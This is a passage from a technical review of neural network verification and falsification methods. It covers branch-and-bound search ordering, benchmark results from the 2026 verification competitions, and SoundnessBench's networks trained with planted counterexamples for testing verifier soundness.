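The second test system is a car engine. For engine models with five layers of 2,048 units, the reachable set of the Bernstein network had about 20 times the volume that Tsujio and colleagues measured by sampling. For the ReLU network it was almost 19,000 times. (The text of the paper describes the Bernstein set as only 19% larger, but the table gives 1,900%.)

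Tsujio and colleagues compared four methods on both systems, with two to ten control steps and a three-hour time limit. S-TaLiRo, used by itself, ran out of time before it found any of the violations deep in the tree. A version of RampoNN with ReLU networks could rule out almost nothing and also timed out. An earlier tool by the same group, which refines the tree without computing reachable sets, finished but found fewer violations than RampoNN. According to the paper's abstract, RampoNN sped up the search by up to 98.27%. If this refers to a reduction in running time, the search was up to about 58 times faster.

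In a further test, RampoNN helped to repair the engine's code. It found a violation in the first version in 40 seconds. A safety check removed that fault but introduced another, which RampoNN found in about a minute. After the next repair, it found no violations in a 17-minute search. However, the paper lists the same code for this repaired version and for the engine in the main comparison, where RampoNN did find violations over ten steps. Unless the settings differed, these results contradict each other.

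Finding no violation would not fully prove the system safe. The discarded regions are safe only if the given limit on the plant model's error is correct, and S-TaLiRo can miss a violation in the remaining regions.

### Proving that every run is safe

A formal verifier computes reachable sets for the whole system to show that none contains a violation. Each control step starts from the slightly oversized set of the step before, so the errors build up. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between four such tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks, whose controllers had at most about a thousand units.

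The benchmarks contained 23 separate problems. At least one tool proved that the property holds in 14 of them, and at least one found a violation in seven. The other two remained open.

| Benchmark | Length of run | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 50 | holds |
| Cart with rotating weight | 5 or 20 s | 10 or 20 | holds for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | 10 s | 50 | holds |
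| Vertical collision avoidance | 10 s | 10 | 3 hold, 5 violated |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | 20 | holds |
| Double pendulum | 0.4 or 1 s | 20 | 1 holds, 1 violated |
| Airplane | 2 s | 20 | violated |
| Attitude control | 3 s | 30 | holds |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 50 | holds |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | open |
| Robot navigation | 6 s | 30 | holds for both controllers |
| Pole on a cart | 10 s | 500 | open |

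The tools found all seven violations by simulation. CORA first simulates random runs, and CROWN-Reach includes a falsifier that samples at random. For the airplane and the double pendulum, JuliaReach started from the highest allowed value of every variable and reached a violation within seven and 18 control steps, respectively. No tool took more than seven seconds to find a violation. A directed search could have saved very little time, so these benchmarks provide almost no evidence about its value.

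Simulation alone is weaker evidence here than for a single network. A simulator solves the plant's equations approximately, and a small error could make a run that narrowly satisfies the property appear to violate it. CORA and JuliaReach therefore compute a guaranteed enclosure around the violating run. Enclosing one run is much easier than enclosing the runs from every possible starting state.

Proofs usually took longer, and the times varied widely between tools. CORA proved the quadrotor property in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 1,024 parts and needed 58 minutes. The controller's training also affected the time. CORA took 412 seconds for a navigation controller with standard training, but two seconds for one trained using whole sets of states.

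The verdict can also depend on how often the network runs. The single pendulum's controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that the property holds at that rate. The fourth, immrax, found a violation under the assumption that the controller responds continuously.

The controllers that Shi and colleagues tested had to stay safe for 200 or 300 steps. In the verification contest, only the cart-pole benchmark ran for more than 50 steps, and no tool could prove its property for all the required starting states. CORA proved it after shrinking the range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting region.

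## Counterexample search inside formal verifiers

RampoNN computes bounds to decide where a separate falsifier should search. Many verifiers for single networks compute bounds and search for counterexamples in the same program. They use branch and bound, which splits a problem into subproblems and tries to prove each one. A failed proof yields an input that may be a counterexample, and the bounds suggest which subproblems are most likely to contain a real one.

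A verifier that first works on the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample can find violations several times faster. This ordering saves almost no time when the property holds, because a proof has to cover every subproblem anyway.

### Branch and bound on a small network

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, and one output O. The property is that O + 2.5 is at least 0 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1, so the score is O + 2.5. For each subproblem, the verifier computes a lower bound on the score and returns a candidate, the input where its approximation of the network reaches that bound.

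1. For the whole problem, the lower limit is −2.1. The verifier runs the real network on the candidate, and the output meets the condition. The candidate is spurious, so the verifier has neither a proof nor a violation.
2. The verifier picks one ReLU and splits the problem in two. The ReLU's input is negative in one half and zero or more in the other. The new limits are −1.8 and −2, and both candidates are spurious again.
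3. The verifier splits both halves at another ReLU. The half with −1.8 gives limits of 0.4 and −0.3, and the half with −2 gives 0.4 and −1.4. Each limit of 0.4 proves the property for its part. The candidate for −0.3 is spurious, but the candidate for −1.4 really violates the property, and the run ends.

Splitting helps because the verifier can only approximate a ReLU whose input may be negative or positive. If the input lies between −1 and 1, a common approximation allows any output up to the straight line from 0 at −1 to 1 at 1. At an input of 0, this allows an output of 0.5, although the real ReLU returns 0. If the lowest score depends on such impossible outputs, the candidate is spurious. After the split, the ReLU always returns 0 in one half and its input in the other, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it.

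Once the verifier has split every ReLU, each remaining subproblem is linear, and a negative limit always corresponds to a real counterexample. This makes the method complete, but a network with 512 ReLUs could produce 2⁵¹² subproblems, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Most runs end much earlier. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the problems produced between 50 and 1,000 subproblems.

A verifier can also split the range of an input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this option for α,β-CROWN and notes that splitting some inputs improves the bounds far more than splitting others. Splitting inputs is inefficient for images, which have thousands of them, so the method in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) splits only ReLUs.

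### Choosing the next subproblem

The run above handled subproblems in the order they arose and computed limits for seven of them. If the verifier had split the half with −2 before the half with −1.8, it would have found the violation after computing limits for five.

The possible saving grows quickly with the number of splits. Suppose candidate counterexamples only become real after ten splits, and the verifier can't prove any subproblem before that. If it works level by level, it must handle 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 subproblems before it reaches the first useful one. A search that goes straight down and always picks the correct half handles 21 subproblems, counting the original problem and two more for each split.

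Oliva, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built, picks the next subproblem by its "suspiciousness":

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p̂/p̂_min

Here p̂ is the subproblem's lower bound, p̂_min is presumably the lowest bound in the tree, depth is the number of splits, and K is the number of ReLUs in the network. The weight λ is 0.5 by default. A subproblem with a very negative bound ranks high because it seems further from a proof. Greater depth also raises the rank because a bound that stays negative after many splits relies less on approximation. A proved subproblem scores −∞, and one with a real counterexample scores +∞.

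On the small network, K is 4 and p̂_min is −2.1. The half with −2 gets 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 2/2.1 = 0.60, and the half with −1.8 gets 0.55. Oliva therefore splits the half with −2 first, which leads directly to the violation.

Suspiciousness is only a rough guide, since a loose approximation can also produce a very negative limit. Oliva has a greedy version, which always follows the highest value, and a simulated annealing version, which sometimes ignores it. If the suspiciousness of two halves differs by Δ, the annealing version chooses between them at random with probability e^(−Δ/T) and otherwise picks the more suspicious one. The temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1% each round. With values of 0.60 and 0.55, this version picks the less suspicious half 48% of the time at first and 19% after 300 rounds.

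An earlier tool, ABONN, uses the same measure in a different search (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*). It adds a bonus of c · √(2 ln N / n) to each half, where N is the number of subproblems under the parent, n is the number under that half, and c is 0.2. The bonus is larger when the search has explored a half less, so the search returns to a half that looks safe after spending enough time on the other.

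Both papers use first come, first served as their baseline and describe it as the classic method. But *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) did not specify the order in which branch and bound should process subproblems, and suggested using earlier bounds to choose it. Speed-ups over this baseline may therefore overstate the gain over a verifier that orders subproblems sensibly.

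### Speed-ups on violated properties

Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 local robustness problems for five image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Two of the networks classify MNIST digits, and the other three classify CIFAR-10 images of things such as cars and animals. For each image, the researchers adjusted ε until the baseline verifier had to split the problem at least once, which excluded violations it could find immediately. The table shows how many problems each tool settled.

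| Network | ReLUs | Problems | First come, first served | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva (greedy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, smaller | 512 | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 |
| Digits, larger | 1,024 | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 |
| Objects, base | 3,172 | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 |
| Objects, wide | 6,244 | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 |
| Objects, deep | 6,756 | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 |

The greedy version settled 539 problems in total, and the baseline settled 276. Both use the same bounds and the same rule for choosing a ReLU, so this is a fair test of the search order. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less fair because α,β-CROWN relies on a GPU for much of its speed, and the tests ran on an eight-core machine with no GPU listed.

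For violations that the baseline also found, the greedy version was about 2.5 times as fast at the median on the base network and about three times as fast on the deep one. Both versions of Oliva took about as long as the baseline on properties that hold, so the 271 problems that the greedy version settled and the baseline did not were probably almost all violations.

The paper's headline speed-up of up to 80 times comes from problems on which the baseline took around 1,000 seconds, the time limit. The median speed-up across all problems was 2.2 times. On one digit problem, the greedy version took 50 times as long as the baseline, which suggests that it followed the wrong branch for a long time.

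Zhang and colleagues tested values of λ from 0 to 1 on 25 problems for the wide network, which helps separate the effect of the property from the effect of going deeper. At λ = 1, suspiciousness depends only on depth, so Oliva goes straight down the tree and chooses at random between equally deep halves. The average speed-up over the baseline was 4.69 at λ = 0.5 and never fell below 3.39. Oliva was therefore at least 3.39 times as fast as the baseline at λ = 1, where it ignores the limits, and using the limits improved on that by at most about 40%. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of Oliva's advantage comes from no longer working level by level.

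ABONN gave similar results on 552 problems, settling 397 while its baseline settled 230. The whole gain came from the CIFAR-10 networks, and ABONN settled slightly fewer of the digit problems than its baseline did. Zhang and colleagues later compared ABONN with the annealing version of Oliva on 34 violated problems. Oliva found several hard violations that ABONN missed, but it had several runs with different random choices, while ABONN always explores the tree in the same way.

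### Why order cannot shorten a proof

A single real counterexample ends the run, so finding it earlier saves the remaining work. However, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) explains, a verifier can prove the property only when it holds on every leaf of the tree, meaning every subproblem that remains after splitting. If a complete proof needs 1,000 subproblems, the verifier has to handle all 1,000, in whatever order it takes them.

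This argument assumes that the order doesn't affect how the verifier splits each subproblem. ABONN may be an exception. When the property held, it took about as long as its baseline on the smaller digit network, but it was still faster on the deep CIFAR-10 network. Fukuda and colleagues suspect that the new order led to a better choice of ReLUs, which would make the tree smaller. However, their published algorithm chooses each ReLU using only the current subproblem, so the order should not affect the choice.

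To shorten a proof, a verifier needs tighter bounds or better splits, or a quick way to rule out whole groups of subproblems.

### Eager falsification: ordering the wrong labels

*Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) splits a robustness problem into one check for each wrong answer the classifier could give. For an image of a 7, the verifier checks separately for each of the nine wrong digits whether any allowed change to the image makes the network classify it as that digit. If it finds such a change for any digit, the network is not robust around that image, and the verifier can skip the remaining checks.

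The order depends on a measure called label affinity. The program first uses bound propagation to find a range for each label's score over all allowed images. Affinity is the highest possible score of the wrong label minus the lowest possible score of the correct one. If the result is negative, the wrong label can never win, so the program drops it. Guo and colleagues give an example in which label 3 is correct and its score lies between 1 and 14:

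| Wrong label | Range of its score | Affinity | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 24 | 24 − 1 = 23 | first |
| 4 | −4 to 8 | 8 − 1 = 7 | second |
| 2 | −11 to 0 | none, because 0 is below 1 | dropped |

Separate ranges for two scores don't show how the scores move together. The weights in this example keep label 4's score at least 1 point below label 3's for every allowed input, so checking label 4 is unnecessary. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly could have ruled out label 4.

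The most likely mistake can change with ε, so a simpler rule that started with the network's second choice for the original image would not always try the most likely mistake first. In one example, a network gives an image of a 7 a 15% probability of being a 3 and a 6% probability of being a 9. When ε is 3, the ranges alone rule out every wrong label and prove the network robust. The label 3 has the highest affinity when ε is 5, but the label 9 has the highest when ε is 7.

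Guo and colleagues added the method to four verifiers (MIPVerify, Neurify, DeepZ and DeepPoly) and tested them on 100 MNIST images with eight networks. In most cases, labels near the top of the list were more likely to have a real violation. With one network, the fourth label had more violations than the first, which the researchers attribute to loose bounds.

The paper reports speed-ups of up to 218 times, but this record comes from a set of images with no violations. On one network with ε = 5, DeepZ proved all 100 images robust in 2,362 seconds. With eager falsification it took 11 seconds, almost all of which went on computing the affinities. The ranges had already ruled out every wrong label, so the order made no difference. Results for DeepZ on another network show how the advantage disappears as ε grows:

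| ε | Images proved robust | DeepZ alone | With eager falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 136 s | 5 s |
| 7 | 98 | 147 s | 13 s |
| 15 | 89 | 176 s | 90 s |
| 25 | 29 | 203 s | 209 s |

DeepZ is incomplete, so it can fail to find a proof for an image that has no violation. The program then has to check every remaining label, so the order in which it checks them again saves no work.

Neurify provides the best test of the order, because it already drops impossible labels. The largest speed-up with Neurify was 4.55, which means 5.55 times as fast, because Guo and colleagues divide the time saved by the new running time. Order alone could hardly achieve that. If one of nine equally hard checks contains a violation, a random order needs five checks on average and a perfect order needs one. The possible saving is smaller if several labels have violations, and zero if none do. The speed-up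 with Neurify was also larger at small values of ε, where violations are rarer. Some of the gain may therefore come from checking the labels separately instead of together.

### Attacking first and proving afterwards

The simplest way to combine search and proof is to run a falsifier for a short time and start the verifier only if the falsifier finds no counterexample. NeuralSAT begins with a random attack, for which Zhang and colleagues cite the FFN paper. Ladner and colleagues describe several other examples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs PGD and then tries to prove the property with two bound propagation methods. NNV tests a fixed number of simulated inputs before it computes sets of possible outputs. It starts with coarse approximations of these sets and moves to exact sets if necessary.

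This order makes sense when the attack is cheap and violations are common enough. Suppose a share q of the problems are violated, and the attack finds a share r of those violations. The attack takes s seconds on average and the verifier takes t. Without the attack, the average cost is t. With it, every problem costs s, and the verifier still has to handle all but a share qr of them. The average cost becomes

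s + (1 − qr)t.

Running an attack first, and the verifier only if the attack fails, saves time on average when qrt is greater than s. Here q is the fraction of problems that are violated, r is the fraction of those for which the attack finds a counterexample, t is the verifier's average running time, and s is the attack's. If 35% of problems are violated, the attack finds 85% of those and the verifier takes 100 seconds, then qrt is 0.35 × 0.85 × 100 = 29.75 seconds. A five-second attack would therefore reduce the average total time from 100 to about 75 seconds, and a 40-second attack would raise it to about 110.

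The calculation assumes that the verifier takes the same time on violated and holding properties. In practice, the time an attack saves depends on how long the verifier would have taken on the violations that the attack finds. If the verifier would have needed only 20 seconds for them, the attack has to take less than six seconds. If it would have needed 1,000 seconds, a five-minute attack roughly breaks even. The better a verifier is at finding violations by itself, the less time a separate attack can save.

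The average time s also depends on the attack's time limit. Successful attacks may end within a second, but the attack runs for the full limit on every property that holds and every violation it misses, which together make up 70% of the problems in the example. If the limit is ten seconds and successful attacks average one second, s is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 10 = 7.3 seconds.

We can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop searching. One more second of search adds an average of 0.7 seconds per problem, because 70% of the problems are still running. Finding another 1% of the violations saves an average of 0.35 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.35 seconds per problem. The extra second is therefore worthwhile only if it finds at least another 2% of the violations.

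## The 2026 verification competition: search and proof on the same problems

The percentages in that example are close to those from the 2026 verification competition (VNN-COMP), in which thirteen tools worked on the same networks and properties. The winning tool found violations in 35% of the problems, and a tool that relied on a plain PGD attack found 85% as many. The organisers mainly wanted to rank verifiers, but the results also allow a broad and current comparison of search with proof.

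### Rules and scoring

The competition's regular track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. Each problem has one property, one network and a time limit. The people who proposed a benchmark set its time limits, which ranged from 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for a large image classifier. The contest has grown quickly. The year before, it had seven tools and 16 regular benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

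Each team used a rented computer and could choose among types that cost the same. One type had 64 virtual processors and no GPU, while the others had fewer processors and a GPU.

A correct verdict earned 10 points, whether it was "violated" or "holds". A wrong verdict lost 150 points, and giving no answer scored zero. Speed didn't affect the score as long as the tool finished in time. Guessing therefore raised a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses were right, since one error cancelled 15 correct verdicts. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100.

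A tool that reports a violation must prove it, so a "holds" verdict counts as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample.

### A plain attack, a black-box search and the winner

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a baseline to show how many problems simple methods can solve, and which benchmarks have become too easy to separate good tools from mediocre ones. SuperSimple first runs PGD. If that finds no counterexample, it computes bounds with CROWN and then with a more precise version, α-CROWN. It never splits a problem, so it returns "unknown" if these bounds are too loose. All of its "violated" verdicts come from PGD.

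α-CROWN uses gradients too, but for the opposite purpose. When a ReLU's input x may be negative or positive, CROWN needs a straight line that stays below the ReLU's output. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 will do, and α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to raise the guaranteed lower limit on the score. PGD adjusts the input to lower the score itself. The lowest possible score must lie between the two results, and SuperSimple can decide the property if PGD gets below zero or the limit reaches it.

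SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, treats the network as a black box. It first runs the network on points from a Sobol sequence, which fills a box more evenly than random draws do, and stops if one of them violates the property. For a single input between 0 and 1, the sequence begins 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.375, 0.875, so each new point lands in one of the largest remaining gaps.

Otherwise SobolBox starts to optimise. Like FFN, it is based on the assumption that violations tend to lie where an output is very high or very low. It takes the points with the most extreme outputs and improves them with a local optimiser and a particle swarm, which is a group of candidate points that move towards the best positions found so far. It also searches near each extreme point for violations.

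Finally, SobolBox checks whether any combination of outputs within the ranges it has found could break the condition. If none could, it reports "holds". This is not a proof, because the ranges come only from the inputs it tried. For example, if an output must stay below 15 and the highest value SobolBox finds is 14.4, it reports "holds", although an untested input might give 15.2.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, starts from the same bounds as SuperSimple and adds branch and bound. The β refers to extra parameters that include each split's condition, such as "this ReLU's input is negative", in the linear bounds. The verifier then doesn't need a separate solver for each subproblem, so a GPU can bound thousands of them at once.

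### What each tool settled

| Tool | Violated | Holds | Errors | Benchmarks with at least one correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 | 24 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 14 | 16 |
| SobolBox | 355 | 204 (not proofs) | 2 | 11 |

SuperSimple settled 46% of all problems and finished ninth. SobolBox entered only 11 benchmarks and finished twelfth. Vibecheck, a complete verifier, finished second, finding 1,161 violations and proving 1,947 properties. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

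These totals do not fully separate search from proof, because α,β-CROWN by default also runs a PGD attack before it tries to prove anything, and the results do not show which part of the tool found each violation. The comparison therefore shows how many violations a simple attack misses, but not how many only branch and bound can find.

SuperSimple's 85% is an average over very different benchmarks. The table shows the number of violations each tool found. A dash means SobolBox did not enter.

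| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| CORA (images) | 127 | 126 | – |
| SAT ReLU (encoded logic problems) | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| SoundnessBench (planted violations) | 45 | 0 | – |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 38 | 35 | – |
| Traffic signs | 36 | 0 | – |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 33 | 33 | – |
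| MalBeWare (malware) | 29 | 29 | – |
| ReluSplitter (mixed) | 24 | 24 | – |
| Collins (wear of aircraft parts) | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| The other 13 | 74 | 26 | 44 |

More than half of the violations come from safeNLP, where PGD found every one. Without that benchmark, SuperSimple's share falls from 85% to 66% (345 of 520).

Some of the other gaps probably have more to do with software than with search. SuperSimple settled nothing on eight benchmarks, including Collins, where SobolBox found all 17 violations. Taking the better of the two falsifiers on each benchmark gives 1,072 violations, or 91% of the winner's total. Of the 110 still missing, 93 are in three benchmarks: SoundnessBench, the traffic signs, and a set of stability properties for a quadcopter's controller.

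The traffic sign networks show how a search can fail even when violations are common. Many of their units use the sign function, which returns only −1 or +1. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so it gives plain PGD no direction to follow. Yet α,β-CROWN found violations for 36 of the 45 properties, 34 of them in under six seconds each.

### Five inputs and thirty inputs

Ladner and colleagues also publish the time each tool took on each problem. For ACAS Xu, which has 47 violated properties and 139 that hold, the results of four tools were as follows:

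| Tool | Violations found | Usual time | "Holds" verdicts | Usual time | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 47 | 0.3–0.5 s | 139 | 0.3–3 s | 5.6 s |
| NNV | 47 | 7–8 s | 130 | 18 s or more | 8.2 s |
| SobolBox | 42 | 0.1–0.5 s | 115 | 65–69 s | 7.4 s |
| SuperSimple | 38 | 0.2–6 s | 54 | 6–10 s | 3.6 s |

PGD did worse than SobolBox, which found every violation that SuperSimple found and four more. All 42 of SobolBox's successes took less than half a second, while its "holds" verdicts took more than a minute. The successes must therefore have come from the initial Sobol points, which SobolBox chooses without using the property. The optimisation that follows, which searches for extreme outputs, added no violations.

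NNV's results support the same conclusion. It found all 47 of its violations within about eight seconds, whereas its fastest proofs took almost 18, so the violations probably all came from its initial sampling. The organisers' summary does not explain how NNV picks its samples, so the property may have influenced the choice. Even so, directed search has very little to add on ACAS Xu.

In the results for individual problems, tools found violations of property 2, the rule about a distant, slow intruder, on 39 networks and proved that the property holds on the other six. The FFN paper's count of 43 unsafe networks is therefore four too high.

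The organisers measured start-up time on trivial networks and subtracted it from the times in the table. With start-up included, α,β-CROWN needs about six seconds to report even the easiest violation. This delay hardly matters for an image classifier that takes minutes to verify, but for a single property of a small network, a short script that tries random inputs would often finish before the verifier had loaded.

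Directing the search made a large difference on safeNLP, a benchmark about chatbots that must recognise certain messages, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark's designers shorten to 30 numbers. A small network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs then classifies the list as positive or negative. To create a property, the designers reword a positive sentence in many ways and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. The network must classify every point in that box as positive.

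PGD, which follows the gradient, found all 662 violations, usually in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. SobolBox found only 203 (31%). It seems to have found these through evenly spread sampling too, because its successes typically took half a second or less and the 20-second limit was probably too short for its optimisation stage.

The difference fits the earlier calculations, in which undirected changes cancel out more as the number of inputs grows. But this is not a controlled experiment, because the two tools differ in more than their choice of inputs.

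### How the choice of problems affects the score

About a third of the properties in the competition were violated, and PGD found most of the violations, but both figures would change with a different selection of problems. α,β-CROWN found violations in 80% of the traffic sign problems, 71% of the CORA problems and 61% of the safeNLP problems. Nobody found any among the 194 problems about networks for databases and video streaming, or among the 200 about vision transformers.

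For the vision transformers, the designers ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts on each candidate image and removed the image if the attack succeeded. They also removed images for which a method like CROWN could quickly prove the property. The remaining images were too hard for the simplest attack and the simplest proof, so SuperSimple settled none of them.

The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf uses a subtler filter. A network predicts how much electricity each generator should produce, and the property limits how badly the prediction may break the physical and technical constraints. The designers adjusted the range of inputs and the permitted error until a simple PGD attack no longer succeeded. α,β-CROWN still found six violations, SobolBox found three, and SuperSimple found none.

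Other filters favoured PGD. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers removed images that plain CROWN could verify but kept some with known adversarial examples, so that the benchmarks could expose false proofs. SuperSimple found 68 of the 71 violations that α,β-CROWN found on these two sets, and proved none of the 400 properties.

The selection of problems can also work against the strongest verifier. Kaulen built a benchmark of 60 problems on specially trained image classifiers by running α,β-CROWN on 60,000 candidates for up to 1,000 seconds each. He then chose problems of different difficulty, including 18 on which the verifier had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, including 11 violations. SuperSimple's PGD attack also found 11 violations, so on this benchmark a complete verifier's extra work went almost entirely into proofs.

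These differences affect whether it is worth running an attack before a verifier. PGD alone settles 70% of the problems in the CORA benchmark but none of the vision transformer problems, where running it only wastes time. The useful figure is the share of one's own problems that have violations, which the competition's average does not reveal.

Removing the violations also makes it harder to catch a faulty verifier. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT answered "holds" on all 200 problems, in about a second each, and got full marks. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them. ACT's answers may all be right, but a program that always printed "holds" would have earned the same score, because no other tool found a counterexample. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that it may not expose unsound verifiers. SobolBox benefited from the same rule on a set of image generators, getting credit for nine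 "holds" verdicts when no verifier proved more than eight. Its two errors also came from that set.

### When a counterexample counts

Until 2025, the organisers allowed a small numerical tolerance in every constraint, including the input limits, when they checked a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues point out that this tolerance can make a property that holds count as violated.

Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, the allowed inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the output must be at most 1. This property holds. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, 1.0001 is also allowed, and its output exceeds 1. One tool could submit 1.0001 as a counterexample while another proved the original property, and both would count as correct.

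This is why the 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers also ignored any output values that the tool supplied and graded only the result of their own run:

| Result of the organisers' run | Points | Does it refute another tool's "holds"? |
|---|---|---|
| The output breaks the condition | 10 | yes |
| The output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 | no |
| The output falls short by more, or the input is not allowed | −150 | no |

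The middle row exists because two computers can compute different outputs for the same input. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because neighbouring representable numbers of that size are 8 apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1.

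The effect in a neural network is usually much smaller, but each unit may add up hundreds of products, and a GPU often adds them in a different order from an ordinary processor. If a condition requires an output of at most 2, one machine may compute 2.0000002 and the other exactly 2, so the input is a counterexample only on the first machine. The new rule protects a tool from a penalty in such cases, but it also means that "violated" and "holds" can still both earn full points on the same problem.

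A fixed tolerance is also stricter for networks with larger outputs. Near 1,500, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a tolerance of 0.0001 is smaller than one rounding step. For an output near 0.001, the same tolerance is 10% of the value.

The verifier NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points on safeNLP for 963 correct verdicts but lost 12,900 for 86 errors, so it scored zero. As with Agate, many of these errors may have been real violations with faulty counterexamples, because NeuralSAT's 573 accepted violations and 86 errors add up to 659, close to the full 662 violations.

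All 14 of SuperSimple's errors came from SAT ReLU, where a valid counterexample has to consist of exact zeros and ones. PGD moves in small steps and can easily stop at 0.999. SobolBox has a mode that rounds its sample points for such problems, which probably explains why it found 49 of the 50 violations there without an error.

### How large the networks are

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, 15 in less than half a minute each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, so the verifier has to cover a much smaller set of inputs than one might expect from the network's size.

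The vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters, but they were harder to verify than a network almost 2,000 times larger, because that network's operations and properties were simpler. Transformers repeatedly multiply computed values by each other, which makes tight bounds difficult to calculate. The designers had already simplified the networks to two or three layers and replaced one of the standard operations with an easier one. The resulting classifiers are right about 60% of the time on unmodified images. Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 properties undecided, with a limit of 100 seconds for each.

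The other networks in the competition include object detectors, aircraft controllers and programs that look up database records. Some have millions of parameters but only two inputs, which suits verifiers that split the input range. On one set of these networks, α,β-CROWN and SobolBox both found all 12 violations.

Verification is much less advanced for language. The safeNLP networks are classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and the properties cover only these networks. The language model that turns sentences into numbers is outside the proof, so the proof cannot detect faults in it. None of the benchmarks the organisers describe contains a model that writes text. Ladner and colleagues do cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), by Duong, Le and Nguyen, two of whom also develop NeuralSAT. Its title describes a step towards verifying large GPT models.

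Memory is one obstacle to larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. The weights alone take up 4 gigabytes. Bounding a batch of 2,048 input regions took almost 27 gigabytes, more than the 24 available on the largest GPU in the competition.

Splitting each layer's calculations between two GPUs halved the memory, but in deeper networks it forced the program to use cruder bounds for some layers. In a six-layer network, some bounds moved by more than 700, which would make them useless for most proofs. A second method split only the stored weights and reassembled each layer when the program needed it. This gave exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks.

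Neither method removes the main bottleneck in branch and bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that most of the memory there goes to the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN keeps for each undecided ReLU, rather than to the weights. A gradient attack stores no such slopes and needs no more memory than an ordinary training step on the same inputs, so anyone who can train a network can also search it for violations, even if no verifier can handle the network.

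## Planted counterexamples: what a failed search shows

When a search finds nothing, either the property holds or the search missed a violation. If no verifier can settle the property, nobody knows which. A failed search can also leave a verifier's mistakes undetected. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported "holds" for every property of the vision transformers. No other tool produced a counterexample, but the organisers later found that a problem with an external solver had made the proofs unsound.

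Test problems with known answers can show whether a failed search missed a counterexample. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) train networks to misclassify chosen inputs that standard attacks fail to find. A verifier that reports "holds" for such a network is wrong, and a falsifier that finds nothing has missed a counterexample. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) instead build networks from logical formulas whose answers they know in advance.

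### Training a network to hide a violation

The original SoundnessBench has 26 small networks with nine architectures, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Each network takes 10, 25 or 75 numbers as input.

For each network, the researchers drew 20 random points and gave each a random label, 0 or 1. The property is local robustness in a box around each point, with an ε of 0.2 or 0.5. In ten of the 20 boxes, they chose a point to become the counterexample. Each of its coordinates differs from the centre's by 98 to 100% of ε, which puts the point next to a corner of the box. The other ten boxes have no planted violation, so developers can't assume that every property is violated.

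Training has two conflicting goals. The network must give the wrong label at the planted point, so training adds a penalty of

max(0, score of the correct label − score of the wrong label + 0.01).

The penalty disappears once the wrong label leads by 0.01, so it does not push the lead any wider. Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the violation easier for attacks to find.

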